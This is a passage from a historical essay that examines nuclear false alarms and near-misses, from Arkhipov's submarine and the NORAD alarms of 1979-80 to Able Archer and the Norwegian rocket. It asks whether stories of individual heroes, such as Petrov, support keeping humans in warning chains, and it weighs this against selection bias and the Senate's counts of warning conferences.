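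The evidence for Arkhipov's veto is weaker. The scene comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board and whose recollections appeared in a Russian book in 2002. He remembered Savitsky shouting "We will die, but we will sink them all", but he did not describe a vote. In his account, Savitsky got his temper under control after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Lewis and colleagues report that B-59 alone required three officers to agree, which makes sense because Arkhipov, a senior officer of the whole submarine brigade, happened to be on board. On the other three submarines, the captain and the political officer were enough.

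Svetlana Savranskaya's 2005 study, *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, shows that the veterans' recollections conflict even about the orders. Ryurik Ketov, captain of B-4, remembered permission to use the torpedo if depth charges ruptured the hull, if the submarine came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. Others remembered needing an order from Moscow in every case. Some veterans also doubted that Savitsky ever meant to fire.

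Arkhipov himself placed the danger later, in the minutes after B-59 surfaced. In a 1997 talk, published in English in 2022, he described American aircraft flying low over the submarine, firing alongside it and dazzling the men on the bridge with searchlights. A captain could easily have taken that for an attack, dived and fired back. Serhii Plokhy follows a similar version in *Nuclear Folly* (2021), in which Savitsky does order a dive and a torpedo, but a signalman gets stuck in the hatch, and the delay gives Arkhipov time to see that the Americans are signalling an apology.

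Witnesses disagree about what Savitsky ordered, when, and how Arkhipov stopped him. They largely agree that an exhausted captain with a nuclear weapon on board was cut off from Moscow and had reason to think he was under attack. Podvig adds that the navy handed such torpedoes over to the crews, and that Soviet weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. No leader, conference call or second sensor could have checked the captain's judgment before a nuclear launch. Of the episodes described here, this one probably came closest to nuclear use, though a torpedo fired at a destroyer would not necessarily have led to nuclear war.

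The probability that a captain would fire may not have been very high. American forces made three of the four submarines surface, and no captain fired. On B-130, Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready torpedoes, but mainly for show, because he feared that the political officer would report him for reluctance. Savitsky's outburst may also have been partly for show.

B-59 is an odd case to cite in support of keeping people in warning chains, because no machine gave a false alarm there. The danger came from a man with physical control of a nuclear weapon, and a coded lock on the torpedo would have removed that danger whether or not Arkhipov was aboard.

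### The night call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who worked for Carter's National Security Council and later ran the CIA, published the best-known account of this call in 1996, which he heard from Brzezinski. At three in the morning, Odom woke Brzezinski to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

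Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to the alarm of 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) uses that date for the call. Lewis and colleagues date it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip caused a similar alarm. Even two versions of nearly the same article give different dates, with November in Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) and June in Kimball (2019), in the Arms Control Association's magazine.

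The table compares Gates's account with the two alarms, and with the October alarm that reached Odom.

| | Gates's account | 3 October 1979 | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 a.m. | 4 a.m. | 8:50 a.m. | About 2:30 a.m. |
| Missiles reported | 250, then 2,200 | 1 | About 1,400 | 2, then 200 |
| Cause | Exercise tape | Rocket debris falling from orbit | Test data in the live system | Faulty chip |
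| Odom's part | Woke Brzezinski | Took a call from the Pentagon | Not recorded | Listened to the Pentagon's conference call |

The call to Brzezinski fits June better than November. At the time Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives for the November alarm, Brzezinski would hardly have been sitting in the dark beside a sleeping wife. The numbers also fit June, because the faulty chip put 2s where there should have been 0s, which could easily turn a row of zeros into 2,200, or into 220, the first figure in the version Lewis and colleagues give. And Odom wrote of the June conference call, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie", a line the National Security Archive used as a headline for a later set of documents. Gates probably remembered the call correctly but attributed it to the cause of the more famous November alarm.

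It is harder to say whether the call went as he tells it. A fact sheet on the June alarm, which Carter read and Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon, mentions no call to Brzezinski. It does record that the satellites and radars never detected a launch, so anyone who looked at the sensors could have known from the start what Odom reported in his third call.

Even if every detail is right, "one minute" was the time left before a telephone call, and the incident, though frightening, probably did not come very close to a retaliatory launch. Carter would still have had to answer, consult and order one within the few minutes available, while the officers with direct lines to the sensors kept telling everyone that nothing was coming.

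### The alarm of November 1979

The November alarm deserves attention even without the call. Technicians were testing software on a computer at North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays, then at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Nobody could reproduce the fault exactly. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing but didn't get the money.

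Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the event to Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, officers noticed within about a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. They held a conference one level below the one that would have included the president, and judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without Carter on board. Inter Press Service and Kimball both write that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown denied that any nuclear forces had raised their alert level, and so did the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979).

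These denials are not independent of each other, and the telegram's purpose was to calm NATO allies shortly before a decision on new missiles in Europe. The National Security Archive's later posting describes a much more serious incident, in which NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. In the White House, David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called Brown's explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball", and Carter wrote on it that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately". Both comments appear in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of declassified records.

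Soviet leaders shared Carter's complaint. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) says defence officials had told reporters that the alert was not urgent enough to notify top officials. Leonid Brezhnev then wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and cited reports that neither Carter nor the defence secretary had heard of it. Brezhnev was worried that the alarm had not reached the president, whereas retellings today tend to focus on how close it came to reaching him. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign.

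If Brown's account is roughly right, the November alarm did not come close to causing a nuclear war. Relations between the superpowers were poor, but there was no crisis, and several separate sensors contradicted the display. Sagan objects that the same fault could have been far more dangerous during a crisis, or if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test. That is a good reason to fear the fault, but it does not mean this alarm came any closer to war.

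The 1979 alarm also shows the limits of Petrov's reasoning. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the American displays showed an all-out attack. An officer who dismissed small attacks and believed large ones would have been right in 1983 but wrong in 1979. In 1979, it helped that officers could check the display against sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer.

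### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. According to the popular account, Russian radar crews mistook it for a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase with minutes to decide whether to fire back.

Lewis and colleagues tell much the same story. They add that even a single missile could have been meant to blind Russia's sensors with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger strike. In their account, officers brought Yeltsin a briefcase within minutes of the launch, and he spoke by telephone with the chief of the General Staff until it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia.

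Podvig thinks the briefcase part of the story probably did not happen. On the day of the launch, the Interfax news agency reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, but it withdrew the story about an hour later. The report could not have been true, because Russia had no missile defences there. The next day Yeltsin announced that he had used the terminal in the briefcase to talk to his commanders. Podvig finds that no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed this, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Podvig relies partly on an oral history workshop that Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist, wrote up in 2015. Pelopidas had also co-written the Chatham House report, which gave the popular version a year earlier.

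The radar detected the rocket, the system apparently raised an alarm, and word reached some command centre in Moscow. Norway had announced the launch in December, but the notice seems not to have reached the radar operators, and the rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the same site.

Whether Yeltsin used the briefcase is disputed, but it makes little difference to how close the incident came to a nuclear launch. Even if he did, the procedure would at most have led him and his commanders to a preliminary command, and no account claims they issued one. They were looking at one rocket, heading towards the North Pole, at a time when few people expected an American attack. An open briefcase means the president knows about an alarm, which may be necessary for him to dismiss it.

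The 1995 Norwegian rocket incident is also a poor example of machine error, because the radar correctly reported a large rocket. The Russian bureaucracy failed to pass on a letter announcing the launch, so a more sceptical duty officer would have had no more information than the real one.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a NATO exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters staff practised going from conventional to nuclear war. It involved no false alarm of the kind Petrov faced. According to the popular account, Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

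The Soviets had some reason to be suspicious. Lewis and colleagues list a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in a preceding exercise, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and NATO staff who called bomber flights "strikes" over the air. Soviet intelligence had been watching for signs of a surprise attack under a programme called RYAN. During the exercise, Moscow sent its London officers a message about an alert at American bases, though no base was on high alert. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their readiness. Andropov, who would have had to take part in any decision, was in hospital on dialysis.

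American intelligence at first concluded, in 1984, that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders with access to secret files, reviewed the evidence and called that conclusion overconfident. It thought that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The board also worried about who was in charge in Moscow, and described Soviet authority to release nuclear weapons as "held captive" to the rapid succession of leaders (quoted in The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*). Its report became public only in 2015.

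The historian Simon Miles disputed the whole story in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argued that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983, and that the Pact's observers watched Able Archer calmly and recognised it as an exercise. Testimony from General Andrian Danilevich, who worked in the General Staff, supports this argument. He said that nobody at headquarters believed there was an immediate threat of a nuclear strike.

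In 2021, the US government released papers by Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. According to these papers, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots saw signs of unusual activity at the time and advised against raising the American alert in response. The board had already concluded that officers in his position acted correctly out of instinct, without enough information to know how serious the situation was.

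Miles and Perroots do not necessarily contradict each other. An air force can load bombs as a precaution while its leaders still believe they are watching an exercise. Perroots's papers are American intelligence on what military units did, so they are weak evidence about what Andropov feared. Miles's archives come from Moscow's allies, and Moscow did not tell them everything. The Politburo and General Staff records that could settle the question remain closed.

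Nuclear use would have required Soviet leaders to choose to strike first. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces, which makes that choice unlikely even if the leaders were frightened. Escalating alerts were a likelier route. If Perroots had recommended a higher alert, Soviet observers could have taken it as confirmation of their fears and raised their own, and each side could have kept responding to the other while aircraft in Germany were already loaded with nuclear bombs. The exercise probably came much less close to nuclear use than the legend suggests, but "the war scare that wasn't" goes too far, because one side seems to have prepared nuclear weapons for use that week and the other had not understood why.

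### Luck or prudence

Lewis and colleagues examine 13 episodes between 1962 and 2002, chosen as cases in which someone contemplated nuclear use and it nearly happened through misjudgment or misperception. They exclude accidents with the weapons themselves and the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they think both sides escalated deliberately. Only four of the 13 are false alarms from early-warning systems. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol", have several times prevented disaster.

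The word "nearly" poorly describes some of these cases. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the Israeli defence minister reportedly asked the prime minister to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. In November 1962, a British intelligence officer in Moscow received a telephone signal meant to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. He correctly guessed that the Soviet authorities had arrested the agent who was supposed to send it, and he did not pass it on. Both episodes ended early with a refusal, and many more decisions would have had to go wrong before nuclear weapons were used. The authors acknowledge that their list is neither complete nor the only possible reading.

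Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, comes to nearly the opposite view in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017). He covers more than three dozen alleged crises and technical incidents, and gives most weight to how the people in charge behaved. He finds that, with rare exceptions, they were careful and responsible. He judges that none of the incidents came especially close, and that some were remote. He does not think luck explains why they ended well.

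Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether Savitsky ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and whether Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming in November 1983. Better records could settle such questions. They have already strengthened Tertrais's case on Yeltsin's briefcase, while the Perroots papers have weakened it on November 1983.

Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose both sides accepted that an episode had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use. Tertrais could fairly call that distant, since it would have ended well 99 times in 100, while Lewis and colleagues could fairly call it intolerable, because they define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, and the consequences are enormous. They cite a 1955 US Army study that set the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States at 1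 in 100,000 a year. A 1% chance in a single night equals a thousand years of risk at that rate. According to Podvig, Soviet designers had an even stricter target for unauthorised launches, wanting one to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

An outcome can depend on both luck and prudence. Arkhipov was prudent, and it was lucky that the brigade had put him on that submarine. If most officers in his place would have calmed Savitsky, the good outcome was robust and Tertrais's word, "prudence", fits. "Luck" is the better word if few would have, because the outcome then depended on who was posted there. There is very little evidence either way. None of the other captains fired, and nearly all the Soviet command centres that received the mistaken alert order of the 1970s ignored it, which slightly favours Tertrais. But the command centres, unlike Savitsky's submarine,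 were not having explosives dropped on them, so their restraint is weaker evidence.

In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials who leave luck out of the history of nuclear crises become overconfident that such crises can be controlled. Each crisis that ends well then looks like proof of good management, which may lead the next leader to take a larger risk. Overestimating control is more dangerous than overestimating luck, because it could lead to a nuclear war rather than unnecessary caution.

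His warning is persuasive, but it doesn't show that any particular episode was close. Someone who attributes every good outcome to luck, or every one to prudence, cannot learn from the record. Exaggeration is also harmful, because a government that credits its survival to heroic duty officers may neglect its launch procedures. It is better to ask what stopped each event from escalating and whether anyone had planned for it. In November 1979 separate sensors contradicted the faulty display, and engineers had designed the system to allow such checks. In November 1983 Perroots had no guidance that would have led him to the right decision, and a colleague might reasonably have made the wrong one.

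Brown's memorandum to Carter is a small example of what Pelopidas fears. Brown had good grounds for saying that the sensors and the officers had done their jobs in November 1979. But he also wrote that the event gave "considerable reassurance on all counts", while Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, complained of "complacency" about false alerts. Less than seven months later, a different fault caused NORAD's computers to report Soviet missiles again. This time Brown told Carter to expect another false alert some day.

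## Which episodes are retold and which are left out

Harold Brown told Carter to expect another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would keep such alerts from getting out of control, according to the National Security Archive. The usual evidence for such safeguards is a handful of cases in which a person doubted an alarm and was right. Choosing cases because of how they ended, which researchers call selection on the outcome, distorts what the cases show about causes. Judging Brown's claim also requires the cases in which people doubted a true warning or believed a false one.

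### Doubt and outcome

The table sorts a few alarms by whether a person doubted the equipment and by how the episode ended. No false alarm has led to nuclear war, so the examples that ended badly come from conventional warfare and air defence.

| | Ended well | Ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone doubted the equipment** | Thule radar, 1960; mistaken Soviet alert order, mid-1970s; Petrov, 1983 | Pearl Harbor radar, 1941 |
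| **Nobody doubted it in time** | Strategic Air Command, 1961; Moorestown radar, 1962 | Korean Air Lines Flight 007, 1983; Patriot missiles, 2003 |

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes the three American alarms of the early 1960s in its 2015 fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. In October 1960 the radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated dozens of Soviet missiles when the moon rose over Norway. Officers had reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In November 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, lost contact with Thule and NORAD at the same time. Its officers feared an attack and ordered the whole alert force to prepare for takeoff. A bomber circling over Thule then made contact with the radar site, and the loss of contact was traced to a single failed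 telephone switch.

The Moorestown alarm came on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. They reported a missile that would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not operating. NORAD learned that the report was wrong when there was no explosion at 9:02.

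Pearl Harbor is a difficult case for anyone who admires scepticism about warnings. On 7 December 1941 two army radar operators in Hawaii detected a large formation of aircraft. The officer who took their call, Kermit Tyler, knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry, but the aircraft were Japanese. Much like Petrov, Tyler weighed a report from new equipment against what he knew of the wider situation, and guessed.

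Hero stories all come from cases in which someone doubted the equipment and things ended well. Suppose there had been 40 alarms, someone doubted 20 of them, and 19 of those 20 ended well. A book could collect 19 true stories about sceptics who were right, but it would not show whether their doubt made a difference. That depends on the 20 alarms nobody doubted. If 19 of those also ended well, doubt made no difference, but if only 10 did, it made a large difference.

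Of the writers on AI, Kania looks furthest beyond this group, with the Vincennes and the Patriot.

### What makes an episode easy to retell

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, studied how organisations learn from the past when they have very few events to learn from. They give three reasons why some events get far more attention than others: an event may have changed the course of history, it may have changed what people believe, or it may work well as a metaphor. Whether Petrov's decision changed the course of history is disputed, but the story of one man against a computer works very well as a metaphor.

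The episode also involves a single decision by a named person who lived to describe it. Petrov gave interviews for years. In 2006 he travelled to the United States to accept an award at the United Nations, and *The Man Who Saved the World*, a Danish film that won the country's main documentary prize, combines footage of that trip with re-enactments of the night. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation best known for its campaigns on AI risk, gave its first annual award to Arkhipov in 2017 and its second to Petrov in 2018, both posthumously. Some people who worry about such risks observe 26 September as Petrov Day.

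NTI tells the story, under the same title as the film, in a collection called "Heroes and Hiccups". Judging by the titles, about half of its 24 entries concern individuals, including a nun who broke into a nuclear site and an analyst who saw the Cuban missile crisis coming. Most of the others are mishaps, and people caused several of them, as in "Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes". The collection therefore includes human failures, but writers on AI tend to retell only the stories about heroes.

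Anniversaries prompt retellings of other alarms too. Kimball's article on the November 1979 alarm came out forty years after it, but that episode has no hero, and he tells it as a story about malfunctioning systems. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) likewise credits the good ending in 1979 to NORAD's access to radar data, while its entry on 1983 describes Petrov's reasoning. An independent check helped in both cases, but most versions of the 1983 story don't name the people who were watching the satellite picture.

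An episode is hard to write about when nobody knows who was in the room, so episodes can be left out even if no one hid anything.

### Three episodes that writers on AI rarely mention

Two of the missing episodes are in Podvig's survey of Soviet false alarms, but neither is among Lewis and Aghlani's twelve.

On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling the division or the army above him. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm went to every higher command centre, including the central command post of the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Something similar happened in March 1979, when a computer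 processed a sample American missile trajectory, meant for calibration, as a real one.

In 1978 the equipment worked as it would have in a real attack. Someone caused the false alarm by skipping a procedure, apparently to impress a visitor, and other people then corrected it. Podvig does not say how they knew, so the episode is hard to place in the table. An officer may have doubted the display, or somebody may have telephoned the radar site. NORAD made much the same mistake nearly two years later, when test data got into its live system. The lesson in both countries was to keep test data away from live displays, and learning it did not require a brave duty officer.

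The alarm also reached the General Staff without anyone at the radar site stopping it, but it did not start the launch procedure. This is some evidence, though from a calmer year, for Podvig's view of what would have happened without Petrov.

The mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s is better evidence about human judgment than Petrov's case, because we know roughly how many command centres received it. The order went to the whole command chain of the Soviet missile forces, from the central command post down to the divisions. Of about thirty command centres, only one, a division, obeyed it. The others recognised the error and ignored the standard procedure. If the thirty decisions were independent, Soviet officers caught this kind of error at least 85% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Petrov's case alone gives a lower bound of only 5%.

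Defenders of human control could emphasize this much more than they do. But the decisions were probably not independent, because all the officers knew there was no crisis and some may have consulted each other. The order was only to go on alert, so obeying it would not have launched anything. Nobody knows how the same officers would have treated a genuine order. If 29 out of 30 would have ignored that too, then ignoring this one doesn't show that they could recognize a false order.

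A high rate of disobedience is less reassuring when a single obedient unit can do the damage. If each of thirty centres obeys a mistaken order one time in thirty, independently of the others, the chance that at least one obeys is about 64%. Soviet designers therefore had good reason to block launches physically in peacetime instead of relying on every crew to spot a bad order.

Podvig suggests that Soviet officers dismissed so many alarms because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, and because they knew their equipment was unreliable. If so, the same officers might have believed a more reliable system, or the same system during a crisis.

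The third episode took place in such a month. On 1 September 1983, twenty-five days before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air-defence forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Chatham House's study of nuclear decision-making, by Unal and colleagues, describes how it happened. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace through an error in using the autopilot. An American reconnaissance plane, which also had four engines under its wings, had been waiting near Kamchatka to observe a Soviet missile test, and radar operators confused the two when their tracks crossed. Ground controllers tried to identify the aircraft by its number of engines, but the weather was poor. Gennadi Osipovich, the fighter pilot following it, reported flashing lights, but the controllers did not reconsider and ordered him to fire.

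Osipovich said in interviews in the 1990s that he had recognised a civilian type of aircraft. He had not told the controllers, and they had not asked. A person in the loop had the information that could have saved the airliner, but he did not think it was his place to press it on the people making the decision. The confusing radar picture contributed to the failure, but judgment and procedure contributed more.

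Petrov and Osipovich served in the same branch of the Soviet forces. If Petrov's decision is evidence of how its officers handled ambiguous signals that September, so is the shootdown, which points the other way. The comparison has limits. There really was an intruder over Soviet territory, the rules allowed officers to shoot it down, and they probably did not think a mistake would risk nuclear war. An officer who would fire on an unidentified aircraft might still hesitate over an unconfirmed missile attack.

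Both the Union of Concerned Scientists and Chatham House mention Flight 007 as background, to show how tense relations were when Petrov's alarm went off. Chatham House also calls it a good illustration of deciding under uncertainty, but its three full case studies are Petrov's alarm, Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket. Unal and colleagues give the sensible reason that two of these cases come from a tense period and one from a calm period, which lets them compare the effects of tension. Because all three ended well, however, the cases cannot show whether tension or human judgment affects how an alarm ends.

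### One case is enough to show what is possible

Defenders of the argument from Petrov can accept all of this and reply that they never claimed to have a representative sample. A single black swan proves that black swans exist, even if the search for it was biased. Chatham House reports that Petrov told Time magazine in 2015, "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms". One false alarm is enough to refute that claim, because it covers every alarm.

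The case also suggests how a person can catch such an error. Petrov drew on things he knew from outside the satellite data, and in 1960 it helped that officers knew where Khrushchev was. The radar software had no entry for the Soviet leader's travel plans, and its designers probably would not have thought to add one. Unal and colleagues accept that programmers could teach a system to distrust a very small attack, but doubt that they could anticipate every situation. A person can bring in a fact that the designers did not know would matter. On this view, even a small chance of catching a fatal error, such as one in ten, justifies employing a watch officer, because a nuclear war is irreversible and the officer's salary is trivial by comparison.

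This is a good reply. Safety engineers similarly fix faults without waiting for a large sample of crashes. The Soviet Union apparently added a second viewing angle after 1983, and one error with a good explanation was enough to justify the change without an error rate.

Research on rare events supports the defenders up to a point. March and colleagues suggest that an organisation with too little history can either examine the events it has in much more detail or simulate experience by working through what might have happened. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) applies the first strategy to aviation. It recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point and having people with different expertise interpret it.

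But March and colleagues also warn that none of these methods is guaranteed to produce valid knowledge. An organisation can agree on an interpretation that is wrong, they point out. Writers on AI largely agree on the lesson of the Petrov incident, though they disagree about whether he told his superiors of the alarm. March and colleagues also observe that a near-collision in the air is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can avoid it. Studying the event more closely will not always settle which reading deserves more weight.

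It is also hard to tell what mattered in a single case. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that investigators may be unable to tell whether a condition that preceded an accident was a cause or a coincidence. Chatham House attributes Petrov's decision largely to his scientific training and his weeks of debugging the computer, and mentions that he was covering for a sick colleague. Putting engineers on watch would be a good idea if his training was decisive, but unnecessary if any officer who looked at the satellite picture would have made the same decision.

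Aviation has a better system, described by Tamuz, in which American pilots report dangerous events in confidence and get limited protection from punishment if they broke a rule. After a crash, analysts search these reports for near-accidents in similar conditions, so they can compare the crash with flights that ended safely. Pilots had reported nearly losing control in the wake of Boeing 757s before several accidents that investigators blamed on that turbulence, but the warning did not reach the right officials in time. Even this system cannot show how often near-accidents happen, because reporting is voluntary and the number of reports can change when the danger does not.

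### How Sagan chose cases

Nuclear forces don't publish reports like those, so historians have to find the dull and embarrassing cases in the archives. Sagan did this for the United States in *The Limits of Safety*, and his method is a good alternative to collecting stories about heroes.

Sagan began with two rival theories. High reliability theory holds that organisations can run hazardous technology safely if they have enough backups, good training and leaders who put safety first. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off others. American nuclear forces had never suffered an accidental nuclear explosion, so from outside they looked like strong evidence for high reliability theory. Sagan worked out what he should expect to find behind that record under each theory, then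 read declassified files on the Cuban missile crisis, the warning system and a bomber crash at Thule.

Sagan's cases are still few, and he was looking for dangerous incidents. But he chose them to test a theory and had to accept whatever the files contained. He found nuclear-armed bombers that had strayed into Soviet warning coverage, officers who had tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders, and radar operators who believed in 1962 that the United States was under attack. He also found cover-ups, which limited what anyone learned.

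Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) sets one of Sagan's discoveries beside the story of Arkhipov. In October 1962, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had an Atlas missile ready for a routine test. As the crisis grew, the base put nuclear warheads on other missiles, then launched the test missile on schedule. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for an attack. Nobody at the base seems to have considered this. The outcome was as good as in Arkhipov's case, even though the people in the loop exercised no judgment.

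His chapter on Thule is even more relevant to the case for adding safeguards. The bomber that reassured Strategic Air Command in 1961 was there to report whether the radar base still existed. In January 1968, a bomber on the same duty crashed near the base with four nuclear bombs on board. Sagan points out that if a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, as they expected to in a Soviet attack. Someone who studied only the 1961 success would have wanted to keep the bombers there.

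A high reliability theorist can answer that the layers of protection worked, because all of these failures ended without an explosion. Sagan's cases do not refute this, but they show that the layers were weaker than the people in charge believed and sometimes interfered with each other.

### Which premises the reply saves

The reply from possibility relies on premise 1, that the system raised a false alarm and Petrov judged it correctly. The evidence for this premise is good. The reply also preserves weak versions of premises 4 and 5, that people sometimes catch false alarms and that a machine can fail where a person does not.

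Petrov's being right does not support premise 2, that war would probably have followed if he had been wrong. Premise 3, that his case is typical, looks weaker when other alarms are considered. Those alarms were set off by moonrise, a telephone switch, a test tape and a demonstration for a visitor. A bomber crew resolved the 1961 alarm, and the 1962 alarm was resolved when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

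Defenders could better support the full version of premise 4, that people reliably catch false alarms, by citing the thirty command centres instead of Petrov, though the reservations above still apply. No collection of stories about people can support the full version of premise 5.

The possibility that an officer will stop a false alarm does not settle whether the post is worth keeping, though defenders may argue that any extra check is worth having. An officer stopped a false alarm one night in 1983, but a demonstration in 1978 showed that an officer can also start one, and Tyler's telephone call in 1941 showed that an officer can dismiss a real attack.

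## False alarms that were never counted

Around the time President Carter visited the Pentagon's command centre in January 1978, Brzezinski asked how likely the American warning systems were to give a false warning. Odom (1978), in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, told him that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were researching the question and would answer soon. The Joint Chiefs cannot have had full records, because the Senate learned in 1980 that nobody had been recording one important kind of false warning.

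Famous cases cannot show how often officers come close to believing a false alarm, because the total number of false alarms is unknown. Five such cases would be half of all false alarms if there were ten, but only one in a thousand if there were 5,000.

### Three levels of conference

The best available denominator comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the false alarms of June 1980. They counted the conferences held in the eighteen months from January 1979 to June 1980. Conferences are formal discussions, held at three levels, in which American command posts decide what a warning means.

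A missile display conference, the lowest level of conference, connects the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. Most are routine, called because a sensor has picked up something other than a threatening launch, or because someone is about to move or adjust a sensor in a way that could produce odd data. There were 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers called another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. NORAD's commander ends the conference by judging whether there is a threat.

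If the commander thinks a threat is possible, the next level is a threat assessment conference. This brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who can order early steps to help the forces survive an attack. There were four in the eighteen months. The highest level, a missile attack conference, brings in the president, but nobody had called one as of October 1980.

There were 3,850 conferences, or about seven a day. A possible threat came up about every four days, and at most four of the 147 possible threats went beyond the lowest level. Defenders of human judgment could use this record as stronger evidence than any story about a hero, because it shows officers routinely dismissing ambiguous warnings. But it does not show that they caught 143 machine errors, because some of the 147 were probably real test missiles that the system had correctly detected but whose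 direction was unclear at first.

The four threat assessment conferences had little in common. The one on 9 November 1979 followed the test data that got into NORAD's live system. The one on 15 March 1980 followed real launches. The Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, after all the command posts had decided that the data were false.

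The cause of the remaining alarm, on 3 October 1979, is not certain. Hart and Goldwater attribute it to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made this explanation look less probable. The radar's software was supposed to tell falling objects from missiles, and Odom thought the cause might never be known. Investigators may have found better evidence during the following year, but Hart and Goldwater do not mention any.

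That alarm could also have been escalated further. Odom wrote in his memo on the "chilling" call that the duty officer should technically have started a NUCFLASH conference, a separate procedure for unexplained launches, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. A stricter officer would have started the conference, and the same radar track would have been recorded as a more serious event. The level a warning reached is therefore a poor measure of how close it came to causing a war.

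### What nobody wrote down

Every routine conference began with a real sensor detection or a change to a sensor. Counts of these conferences therefore exclude incidents caused by false data that arose inside the computers and communications equipment, as happened in November 1979 and June 1980. Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of such failures before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought these failures might happen two or three times a year.

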